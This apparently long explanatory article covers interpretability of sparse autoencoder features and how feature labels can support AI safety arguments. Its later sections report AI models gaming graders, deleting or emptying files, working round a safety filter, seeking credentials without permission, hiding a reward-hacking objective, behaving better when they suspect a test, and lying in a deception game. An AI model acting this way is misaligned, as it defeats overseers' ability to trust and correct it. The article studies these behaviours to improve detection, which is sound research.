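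Recording was also misleading. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly related to brightness. They suggest that the apparent link came from differences between stages of the game.

The example shows that a unit can be necessary for a behaviour without representing it. Under Harding's conditions, the label "Donkey Kong" would be justified only if the chip also used the transistor's activity as information about the game. The example doesn't prove that these methods fail on brains or language models, which might divide up their work differently from a chip.

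### Three ways to change a feature

Researchers can intervene on a model feature by *ablation*, *activation patching* or *steering*. Suppose an "apologies" feature has an activation of 5 at the end of an email that apologises for a late delivery, and the model gives a 30 percent probability that the reply begins with "No problem". For an otherwise similar email without an apology, the activation is 0 and the probability is 10 percent.

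| Method | What the researcher changes | Invented result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets the activation in the apology email from 5 to 0 | "No problem" falls from 30% to 18% | The model's prediction for this email depends on the feature's activity |
| Activation patching | Copies the activation of 5 into the email without an apology | "No problem" rises from 10% to 22% | Changing this feature alone can produce part of the difference between the emails |
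| Steering | Adds a chosen amount of the feature's direction to the activations for an unrelated email | Replies become more forgiving | Pushing the activations in this direction can change the model's behaviour |

In the patching example, the feature reproduces 12 of the 20 percentage points that separate the two emails. This doesn't mean that it carries 60 percent of the information about apologies, because its effect may depend on the activity of other features.

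Steering gives the weakest evidence about how the model normally works, because the researcher can push a feature to a value it never normally reaches or turn it on in a context where it is normally never active. It is still the right test if the aim is to control the model. To support a claim about how the model normally works, the researcher should also show that the feature affects the model's output at its usual values, on text that activates it without intervention.

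None of these results confirms the label by itself. If the feature responded to polite endings rather than apologies, ablating it could also make "No problem" less likely. The researcher should repeat the experiment with blunt apologies and with polite emails that contain no apology. If the label is right, ablating the feature should have the predicted effect on the blunt apologies and little effect on the polite emails.

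### Leaving the autoencoder's error in place

The autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, which can spoil an experiment. Let *h* be the original activations at one token, *z* the list of feature activations, *D* the matrix of feature directions and *b* the fixed offset. Then

*h* = *b* + *Dz* + *e*

where *e* is the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If a researcher changes *z* to *z′* and puts *b* + *Dz′* back into the model, the model loses *e* as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps it:

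*h′* = *b* + *Dz′* + *e* = *h* + *D*(*z′* − *z*)

The change to the activations is then exactly the change in the feature, multiplied by its direction.

For example, suppose the activations are *h* = (3, 2), and the autoencoder has one feature with direction (1, 0), an activation of 3 and no offset. The reconstruction is (3, 0), so the error is (0, 2). Suppose the model's output is the second number in *h*, so the feature has no effect on it.

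| What goes back into the model | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The original activations | (3, 2) | 2 |
| The reconstruction with the feature unchanged | (3, 0) | 0 |
| The reconstruction with the feature set to zero | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The original activations minus the feature's contribution | (0, 2) | 2 |

The fourth row shows that the feature has no effect on the output. The drop from the first row to the third came from losing the error, as the second row shows. Comparing only the first and third rows would wrongly suggest that the output depended entirely on the feature.

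The same mistake can also hide a real effect. If the output were the first number minus 1.5 times the second, it would be 0 for both the original activations and the reconstruction without the feature, but −3 after the error-preserving edit.

Comparing the second and third rows gives the right answer here because the output is a simple sum. Real models have nonlinear steps, so a feature's effect may change when the error is missing, which makes it safer to keep the error.

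### Controls for an intervention

Changing only the intended feature doesn't guarantee that its meaning explains the effect. Several controls help to rule out other explanations:

- Make edits of the same size along random directions, and ablate other features that are active about as often and as strongly. A large enough edit in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so the target's effect should be larger than the effects of these controls.
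- Use values that occur naturally. For patching, these can come from a real passage. A feature that is nearly always active may never be at zero, so replacing its activation with its average is often better than removing it.
- Measure off-target effects. If ablating the "apologies" feature also makes the model worse at arithmetic and French, the drop in "No problem" may be part of general damage.
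- Run the whole procedure without changing the feature. With the error-preserving edit, the output should stay exactly the same, and any difference points to a fault in the code.

Values that are natural on their own can still form an unnatural combination. An activation of 5 for "apologies" may be common, but not in a passage where every feature for emotion is at zero. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that keeping the error doesn't solve this problem. Choosing pairs of passages that differ in little besides the concept helps.

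### A used feature that the model can do without

Removing a feature may have no effect because another feature does the same job. Suppose that a model's output is the larger of two activations, *A* and *B*, and that both are 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

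The monkeys' recovery after activity in LIP stopped is similar, except that their brains needed time to adjust, whereas the backup in this example is already active.

Patching can reveal an effect that ablation misses. On an input without the concept, both activations are 0, and raising *A* alone to 1 raises the output to 1. Researchers can also ablate groups of features with similar labels or activation patterns, but testing every combination isn't practical, since 1,000 features already form 499,500 pairs. Therefore, if ablating a feature doesn't change the output, that supports only the claim that the model didn't need the feature for this task while the rest of the network was intact.

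### An edit that works through an unused route

Patching and steering can mislead researchers by producing the expected effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen when researchers patch along a single direction in activation space. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that such a direction can combine a part that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but is normally inactive.

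A neuron can be active exactly when a concept is present without the network using it. For example, a network might have three neurons whose activations are (1, 0, 1) when the concept is present and (0, 0, 0) when it is absent. The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it is 1 with the concept and 0 without it. The network uses only the third neuron, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

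The direction (1, 1, 0) points equally along the first and second neurons. Patching along it copies only the part of the difference between the two inputs' activations that lies in that direction. The full difference is (1, 0, 1), and the part copied is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Adding this to the activations without the concept gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1.

The patch reproduces the concept's full effect without changing the only neuron that normally causes it. The first neuron supplied the information, and the edit passed it to the second. Patching the first neuron alone would leave the output at 0, and so would patching the second alone, because the second neuron has the same value on both inputs. Splitting a direction into parts like these and testing each one is therefore a useful check.

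Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that intuitive and desirable explanations can also fail this kind of check. They argued that the illusions reported in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

A network that outputs the sum of two neurons' activations illustrates the objection. If the activations are (1, 0) on one input and (0, 1) on another, the output is 1 both times. Copying the first neuron's activation from the first input to the second gives (1, 1) and an output of 2.

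The first neuron's direction, (1, 0), splits into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Moving along (0.5, −0.5) never changes the sum, and the part along (0.5, 0.5) looks dormant because the sum, which it does affect, is the same on these two inputs. By this test, the patch seems to work through a route the network doesn't use, even though the network does include the first neuron's activation in the sum.

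The reply is right that two inputs are too few to call a route dormant, since the sum would vary on others, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1). The warning still applies to the three-neuron network, where the second neuron is zero on every natural input. A researcher who suspects an unused route should check whether the part that affects the output ever varies across a wide range of ordinary text.

### Whether selective units matter more

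Morcos and colleagues (2018) silenced units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for a class of images poorly predicted how much silencing it reduced the network's overall accuracy. This is evidence against one version of an assumption researchers often make, that the units most closely associated with a concept also have the largest effect. The study also found that networks that generalised well tended to depend less on any single unit.

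That result doesn't contradict the finding by Zhou and colleagues that removing a selective unit tends to harm recognition of its own category. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common categories and losing a unit lowers accuracy on only one of them, from 80 to 30 percent, overall accuracy falls by just 0.05 percentage points. A unit can matter a great deal for its own concept while barely affecting average performance, so the test has to measure the specific effect we would expect if the unit's label were correct.

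Guo and colleagues compared association and effect for sparse autoencoder features in four language models: GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included naming a country's capital or language, finding antonyms and doing simple arithmetic.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 percent as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An importance score based on the features' activations was used to select 39 features. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, even though it changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd-ranked feature. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 40.3 percent. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it shows that a feature's rank can fail to match its effect on the output, but not how often this happens.

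For the main comparison, they predicted the effect of each ablation in two ways. The first used a *probe*, a straight line fitted to show how the output varies with a feature's activation across ordinary prompts. The second used the *gradient*, which measures how fast the output changes when each activation changes slightly. If the output rises by 0.02 when a feature's activation rises by 1, lowering the activation by 3 should lower the output by about 0.06.

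| | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ablations for which the prediction had the right sign | 91–97% | 17–35% |

These figures cover only ablations that had some effect. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It read each feature only at the last token. In three of the four models, about a third of the tested features had a predicted effect of nearly zero but a larger gradient estimate, and almost all of these features were never active at the last token.

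For features chosen by the importance score, the gradient estimate of steering's effect was also much smaller than the probe's coefficient, typically 3 to 5 percent of its size. In small steering experiments, the gradient estimate closely matched the actual effect.

Sets of up to ten features selected by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than sets selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task. They also outperformed sets selected by the importance score in three of the four models. Gradients take far less computation than ablating every feature, so they are a sensible way to choose which features to test.

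The gradient estimate is only an approximation, however. It was off by more than half for most features when the researchers steered five times as far as a feature's highest observed activation. Even an accurate estimate only predicts what an edit will do, so it doesn't show that the edit works through the same computation the model normally uses.

### Features that match a concept but stay inactive

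Association can also mislead when researchers identify a feature by its direction, counting a concept as found if the feature points almost the same way as the concept's known direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked whether such features were also active when the concept was present, and whether removing them had any effect.

Most of the work used a tiny artificial network that represented 22 concepts well in eight dimensions, so the right answers were known. A well-trained autoencoder had a closely matching feature (cosine similarity of at least 0.90) for all 22 concepts, but two of those features (9 percent) were never active for their concept. A deliberately poor autoencoder had close matches for 18 concepts, and three of those matches (17 percent) were inactive.

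The figure of "up to 77%" for the poor autoencoder in the paper's abstract is misleading. In an earlier run, 17 of the 22 best matches (77%) were inactive, but only one of those 17 met the 0.90 standard, and the others were already poor matches.

The inactive features in the well-trained autoencoder had similarities above 0.999, ignoring sign. The network had stored two concepts in opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder had learned one feature for the line. Feature activations can't be negative, so the feature responded to one concept and stayed at zero for the other.

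Steering still worked for both concepts. When Bal pushed the activations in the negative direction, the output for the other concept rose by 203 to 310 times the average change in the remaining outputs, even though the feature was useless for detecting that concept.

The problem with these features is their hit rate of zero, although Bal calls them "causally inert". A label based on what activates a feature would not have this problem. The audit is most relevant when researchers choose features by their direction, and it shows why successful steering can't replace a test of whether a feature detects the concept.

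Evidence from real models is still limited. Bal tested 83 concepts on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using a lower similarity threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts matched a feature, and one of those seven features was inactive. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of matched features that are inactive runs from less than 1 percent to about 58 percent.

### A complete procedure on a neutrino model

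*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, by Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), combined many of these tests in one procedure. Their model, PolarBERT, analyses simulated data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from particles called neutrinos. PolarBERT condenses each event into a summary of 256 numbers. A small network, the *direction head*, uses this summary to estimate the direction the neutrino came from.

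The researchers trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on these summaries. They divided a million events into separate sets for training the autoencoder, checking its reconstructions, finding features, validating labels and testing effects. They also fixed the pass marks for each stage before running it:

1. A feature becomes a *candidate* if it separates events with and without the concept with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of at least 0.75. It must also do so when the two groups are matched for other properties, such as the number of light pulses and the total amount of light. A feature that passes the matched comparison but has a lower AUC can go forward as a secondary candidate.
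2. A candidate becomes *validated* if it passes again on new events, without any change to the feature or the threshold.
3. A validated feature becomes *causal* for a particular head if removing it has a large enough effect on that head's output. The effect must be at least two standard deviations above the average for 20 control features that are active about as often. It must also be specific to the concept or go in the predicted direction, depending on the head.

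The best feature responded to bright, "clean" events, in which few pulses were of a kind prone to noise. Its AUC was 0.91 on new events and 0.79 after matching, so the label passed this test. But removing the feature increased the direction head's error by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the controls. Giving noisy events the activations typical of clean ones had no effect.

The researchers then trained an *uncertainty head* to predict the size of the direction error from the same summary. Brightness and noise should matter for this task. The table compares the two heads. For the uncertainty head, it uses the change in log(predicted error + 1°).

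| What the researchers removed | Change in direction error | Change in log of predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| The "bright and clean" feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 features that are more active on cleaner events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| The "noisy event" feature | 0.00° | −0.059 |
| 135 features that are more active on noisier events | −0.01° | −0.085 |

An increase of 0.31 would turn a predicted error of 9 degrees into one of about 12.6 degrees. In all four autoencoders that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained, the "bright and clean" feature was causal for the uncertainty head but not for the direction head. They conclude that "represented but not used" describes a feature's relation to a particular reader.

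Removing whole families of features tested for redundancy. If the direction head could switch between many features for clean events, removing 194 at once should have changed its output. In three of the four autoencoders, the removal made no difference. In the fourth, the direction changed by about 10 degrees, because the family happened to include a feature that the autoencoder needed for accurate reconstructions in general.

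A similar feature in the main autoencoder shows why the label and the effect need separate tests. Its average activation rose with brightness, but it couldn't reliably separate bright events from dim ones, so it failed validation as a brightness feature. Still, setting it to zero raised the direction error by 15.0 degrees on bright clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim ones. Raising its activation above the natural value also increased the error. The direction head's accuracy depends on this feature staying near its usual value, but the head doesn't use higher activation as a signal of a brighter event.

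Repeating the work with new autoencoders weakened one of the other results. The "noisy event" feature passed every validation test only in the main autoencoder. Two of the three new ones had a similar feature, but removing it changed the uncertainty head's output too little to pass, and the third had none. The family of 135 features had a small effect in the expected direction in every autoencoder, so the claim is better supported for the family than for the single feature.

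When the researchers removed a feature, they passed the whole reconstruction to the head and lost the autoencoder's error. Reconstruction alone changed the estimated direction by 0.65 degrees on average. That is small compared with the 56 degrees caused by replacing the summary with its average, but much larger than the effect of the "bright and clean" feature. The control removals used the same kind of reconstruction, so the comparison with them is still evidence against a specific effect on direction. The researchers could have measured that effect more accurately by keeping the error when they removed the feature.

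## Deciding what a feature label can support in a safety argument

A *safety argument*, or safety case, is a set of claims and evidence meant to show that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. A labelled feature can play four roles in such an argument. Investigators can treat its activity as a lead to follow up, or as evidence that the model is processing a certain concept. They can use it to trigger an alarm while people are using the model. They can also cite its inactivity as evidence of absence, as in "the deception feature was never active".

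| Use of the label | Error that matters most | Tests it can't do without |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for investigators | A wrong label that investigators accept as the explanation | Reading the activating passages, then confirmation by a method that doesn't use the feature |
| Evidence that the model is processing a concept | Activity with some other cause | Hard negatives, rival descriptions and precision on the same kind of text, plus an intervention if the claim is that the concept affects behaviour |
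| Alarm in deployment | A missed case, within the number of false alarms that reviewers can handle | Hit rate and false-alarm rate on deployment text at a fixed threshold, and a comparison with a simple probe |
| Evidence of absence | A missed case | Hit rate on the dangerous cases themselves, in every form they might take |

### Leads for investigators

A label used to find leads can be useful even if it is often wrong, because a false lead usually wastes only a few hours. Anthropic used features this way on transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's April 2026 system card, the document a laboratory publishes about a new model and the tests it ran. The team picked features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation reached the top 1 percent of a comparison set. A Claude model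 then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature had an uninteresting cause, such as a story whose character invokes the concept. People read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for the criteria that would decide its score. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature was active while it considered emptying them. The labels only had to help someone find the transcripts, because the transcripts recorded what the model did.

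A threshold at the top 1 percent flags about one ordinary transcript in 100 for each feature. Twenty features that vary independently would together flag about 18 percent of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99²⁰), so the filtering matters as much as the labels. Reviewers also can't tell from the flagged transcripts how many bad ones the features missed.

OpenAI researchers found a lead of this kind in 2025. After they fine-tuned a model on a narrow set of wrong answers, such as bad advice in one field, it began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They compared feature activations before and after the fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature, which responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering with the feature could produce or suppress the bad behaviour, but, as with any steering result, this doesn't confirm the label.

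Also in 2025, a blind audit tested whether such leads help find something a model's developers have hidden. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams looked for this objective without knowing what it was. Three succeeded, using SAE features, the training data and behavioural tests, while the fourth could only query the model and failed. Because the successful teams had several tools, their success doesn't show how much the features contributed. A later result reported by Šekrst and Geld suggests a limit. An automated auditor with a natural language autoencoder traced the behaviour to its cause without the training data, which auditors using earlier tools such as SAEs had not managed.

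### Evidence that a model suspects a test

If a model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested, its test results will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to study this with labelled features before the model's release in 2025.

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the features whose activity grew most had labels such as "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". In one set of 100 invented scenarios, the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so the model's remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase.

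None of these labels mentions testing. The scenarios were artificial, so a feature that responds to artificial text should be active on them whether or not the model infers that it is being tested. But both versions of the model received the same prompts, so the increase shows that the final version represented the signs of artificiality more strongly.

Anthropic then *inhibited* the features by steering the activations in the opposite direction. It tested ten SAE features and four directions obtained by subtracting activations on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

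| Condition, on the 100 scenarios | Model writes that it may be in a test | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | over 80% | 0% |
| One of the 14 directions inhibited | significantly less often | 0% to 8–9%, mostly 5% or less |
| One of ten random SAE features inhibited | reduced, but by less | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, unchanged | – | about 11% |

The results with random features make it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have had this effect. Still, a rate of 1 percent represents a single scenario, and the team had adjusted the steering strength to produce visible effects without making the output incoherent. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the directions that reached 8 or 9 percent than for those at 1 or 2. The effect also varied between tests, with misaligned actions rising from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research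 but staying at zero on a test about financial crime.

To check whether the features matter when nobody interferes with them, the researchers had an earlier version of the model respond ten times to each of the 100 scenarios. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misalignment weakly, but better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small part of the variation.

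These results support the claim that internal signs of artificiality made the model behave somewhat better on some tests, but they don't establish that the model believed it was being tested. Anthropic suggests that recognising an evaluation might simply make the model's ethical principles more salient.

#### What an active feature leaves open

The Mythos Preview card describes a case in which a feature label could mislead even though it seemed apt. A safety filter blocked the model from adding a risky setting to a script, and the model planned to leave a way for the user to add it later. Features for policy violation, evasion and secrecy became active, although the text at that point mentioned none of these. A separate tool that describes activations in words portrayed the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check and were not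 evidence that the model considered it wrong, so they would not have justified saying that the model knew it was breaking the rules.

A label can also fail to predict the effect of an intervention. In another episode, the model was searching for login credentials it did not have permission to use. Inhibiting a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model kept to ordinary methods. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model refused the task as unsafe. Someone who ran only one of these experiments might conclude that the feature causes unsafe actions or that it prevents them, depending on whether they inhibited or strengthened it.

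To detect suspicion of being tested, the Mythos Preview team relied mainly on the tool that puts activations into words and on probes trained on contrasting prompts. The team found signs of suspicion, mostly unspoken, in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in simulated audits, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 percent. It found signs of suspicion in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company. That rate is low, but ordinary coding is an easy comparison. Anthropic notes that false signs of suspicion could be more common in higher-stakes real work, which would be a better source of hard negatives. The two methods also agreed only weakly with each other.

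By June 2026, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent scored 6 or more, the level at which suspicion of a test appeared to shape a choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6 percent for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and doesn't require an effect on any choice.

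cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair. A judge's opinion that a state shaped a choice is weaker evidence than an intervention with controls, and a safety argument needs the size of the effect more than the frequency of the state.

### Alarms in deployment

A feature is harder to use as an alarm than as a lead, because an alarm has to catch most cases as they happen without going off more often than people can check. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so even a small false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed.

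The obvious alternative to a feature is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's original activations, with weights trained on examples that people have labeled as containing the concept or not. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind compared how well the two detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training. A classifier based on the single best SAE feature didn't fit even the training examples well. Combining about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

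Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did not outperform classifiers built on the original activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. This is partly because an SAE computes its features from the activations and can't add information about the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that some apparent advantages of SAE features shrink when classifiers built on the original activations can also combine information from several tokens.

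*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception classifiers that used SAE features with ones that used the original activations, at a layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma 2 27B. The features did about as well as the activations or slightly worse on most datasets. The main exception was a setting in which deception overlapped with pressure to cause harm, where the features improved some scores. Because the classifiers could use many features at once, these results don't show that a single feature labelled "deception" would do as well.

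The case for using a feature as an alarm is strongest when there are too few labeled examples to train a probe. But without labeled examples, nobody can measure how often the alarm catches real cases. The feature can still help find candidate cases, which people can then label and use to train and test a probe.

### Silence as evidence of absence

Suppose that investigators watch a feature labelled "deception" during a task and it stays inactive. How much this should reassure them depends on the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

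odds of deception after silence = odds before × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*)

The table assumes a 1 percent chance of deception beforehand and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Hit rate on deception of this kind | Chance of deception after silence |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 0.81% |

If a feature's hit rate is 20 percent, finding it inactive lowers the risk only slightly. The false-alarm rate *f* has little effect on this result, because 1 − *f* is close to 1 for any feature that is usually inactive. High precision helps only when the feature is active.

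A safety argument needs the feature's hit rate on dangerous cases, but investigators have few of those. If a laboratory has 12 confirmed examples of a model deceiving its developers and the feature was active on all 12, the true hit rate could still be as low as 78 percent. By the rule of three, supporting a hit rate of 99 percent takes about 300 examples without a miss. Laboratories can produce more examples by telling a model to lie or by training one to have a hidden aim. Applying the hit rate on those examples to a model that deceives without instruction assumes that the feature responds the same way to both. The only direct test of that assumption requires more cases of uninstructed deception.

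Watching for longer doesn't necessarily help. If a feature misses each deceptive act with an independent chance of one half, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000. But if it always misses half of the kinds of deception, for example because a narrower feature has absorbed them, the chance that it misses ten acts of the same kind is still one half.

Evidence from tests also may not apply to deployment. A deception feature may be inactive in a test because the model didn't deceive anyone there. That reading is accurate, but it doesn't show what the model would do in a situation that looks real.

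#### Deception features while models lied

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception-labelled features on models that were lying. They adapted a party game with secret roles. Each model received a record of earlier rounds, was told it was the hidden leader, and had to answer when other players asked which side it was on. A truthful answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, but the rates varied, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials.

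The team examined labelled features for a Gemma 2 model. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team searched for features with deception-related labels and turned them to their lowest setting, but the model still lied. Turning down features for bananas in the same way did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

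DeLeeuw and colleagues call the results preliminary. The samples were small, with between 2 and 30 trials per model, and they use the description "dormant in most" without reporting how often each feature was active. Turning down labelled features also can't show that the model lacks a representation of deception, since other features may serve the same function. The most likely explanation for the results is that an automatic label such as "misinformation in news contexts" describes text *about* falsehoods, and a player's claim to be on the other side contains no such text. A search by label can also pick up loosely related features. The list in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) includes "secret", "reveal" and "disclosure" alongside "deception and perception".

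Whatever the cause, anyone who took the inactivity of those four features as a sign of honesty would have cleared models that were lying.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also compared a model's average SAE activations when it carried out an illegal trade with those when it refused, and the two groups separated clearly. But the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". These features may distinguish a response that places a trade from one that doesn't, a difference that a reader could see in the text.

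#### How laboratories have used silence

In the Sonnet 4.5 investigation, Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training. It cited this as evidence that the model was not trying to fool its evaluators, but added that the experiments were "far from airtight". The caution is necessary because the search ranked features by how much their activity had grown, so it would have missed a deception feature that was equally active in the early and final versions.

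The Mythos Preview card interprets the absence of relevant active features in two different ways. In one episode, the model had been told not to read certain records, but it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign of a genuine accident. In another episode, the model deleted a test file. A tool that translates activations into text repeatedly described reasoning about how a grader would react, but no SAE feature for grader awareness was active. Anthropic suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

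Both readings are reasonable because the first episode included a *positive control*, a check that an instrument can detect the thing in question under the same conditions, and the grader episode did not. In the first episode, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active as soon as the leaked answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion were active later, when the model widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. The autoencoder therefore had relevant features, and they worked in that transcript. This strengthens the case for an accident, although planning a search is a different activity from concealing an answer.

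### Hypotheses only, or part of the evidence

An early version of the paper by Peng and colleagues was titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". They argue that SAEs have failed at tasks in which researchers specify a concept beforehand and want to detect or control it, and succeeded when researchers don't know which concept matters, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. In the version for a 2026 conference, they used a milder title and allowed that SAEs may also improve at detecting or controlling known concepts.

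Peng and colleagues argue that once researchers have used a feature to find a possible concept, they can mark the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature. If "surprise" seems to predict clicks, people can mark which headlines are surprising and check whether those headlines get more clicks. A feature that misses half the surprising headlines does little harm, because the final result doesn't depend on it. Peng and colleagues contrast this with detection and steering, where an unreliable feature damages the result.

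The safeguard is weakest for the concepts that matter most to safety. People can mark a headline as surprising, but they can't tell from the text whether a model suspects it is being tested or has a hidden aim. Šekrst and Geld make the same objection to the advice that users of natural language autoencoders should verify what the descriptions suggest. Ordinary behaviour can be checked independently, but a hidden objective is known only when researchers have planted it in a model built for the purpose. Šekrst and Geld also warn that a regulator might treat the absence of a worrying description as clearing the model.

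The opposing view is that imperfect labels can still add weight to behavioural evidence. Suppose that behavioural tests leave odds of 1 to 50 that a model has some dangerous tendency, and that a certain feature result is three times as likely if the tendency is absent. The odds then fall to 1 to 150. This argument requires an estimate of that factor of three, and it requires the two kinds of evidence to fail for different reasons. If the model recognised the tests, that could explain both its good behaviour and the low feature activity, and the feature result would then add almost nothing to the behavioural evidence.

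The Sonnet 4.5 study is the best argument for giving labels some weight. Behavioural tests alone found no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios. The interventions, which used random features as a control, gave a reason to trust that result less, and nobody had to settle exactly what "fake or suspicious content" meant. A moderately supported label can reasonably raise a concern, because a mistake usually leads to further investigation. Using a label to remove a concern requires a measured hit rate, because a mistake then means releasing a dangerous model.

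### Published standards

There seems to be no widely used standard for interpretability evidence in safety cases. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes its experiments with several methods, including SAE features, as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The Sonnet 4.5 card recommends examining a model's internals as a standard part of testing before release. That would be a start, but a standard would also have to define what counts as a pass.

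Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows where such evidence enters a larger argument. It divides the case about misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings into eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting the model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, concerning experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. A feature label can be one of many results supporting the last of these, which puts it at least two steps from the conclusion. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

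The evidence grading by Lamsiyah and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest thing to a standard for the label itself. In a safety case, each sentence that mentions a feature would need its own grade. There might be strong support for "the feature was active on 30 transcripts" but almost none for "the model suspected a test in 30 transcripts".

### A complete file for "suspects it is being tested"

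All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher finds feature 31,077, which an automatic pipeline has labelled "suspects it is being tested", and writes down the claim before running any tests:

*In emails that give an AI assistant a task at a company, the feature's activation exceeds 4 when the model suspects a test, and rarely otherwise, whatever the task. The model uses this activity in deciding how to act.*

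Nobody can observe suspicion directly, so the researcher counts the concept as present if the model writes, without prompting, that the situation may be a test. This will miss unspoken suspicion. The researcher measures the feature on the email alone to make sure it isn't responding to the model's own words.

The model's responses expressed suspicion about 100 of 400 new emails. The feature was active on 82 of those 100 (a hit rate of 82 percent) and on 36 of the other 300 (a false-alarm rate of 12 percent). These results support the label, but "looks artificial" and "text about testing AI" might fit them just as well, because many tests are clumsily written.

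| New texts | "Suspects a test" predicts | "Looks artificial" predicts | "About testing AI" predicts | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests built from real company emails, about which the model voices suspicion | active | inactive | inactive | 11 of 40 |
| Real users' emails with placeholder names and stock phrases, about which it voices none | inactive | active | inactive | 29 of 40 |
| Real emails that discuss how laboratories test AI | inactive | inactive | active | 5 of 40 |

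The first row is stronger evidence against the original label, because the feature was usually inactive even though the model wrote that it suspected a test. The 29 emails in the second row are weaker evidence, because the model may have suspected a test without writing so. The researcher changes the label to "signs that a situation is made up" and tests it on new emails. Raters who haven't seen the activations judge 100 of them made up and 100 realistic. The feature is active on 88 of the made-up emails and 7 of the realistic ones.

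Next comes invariance. Each made-up text has a realistic counterpart on the same subject.

| Form of the text | Active on made-up versions | Active on realistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| English emails, reworded | 45 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| German emails | 41 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Long records of work with files and software | 19 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
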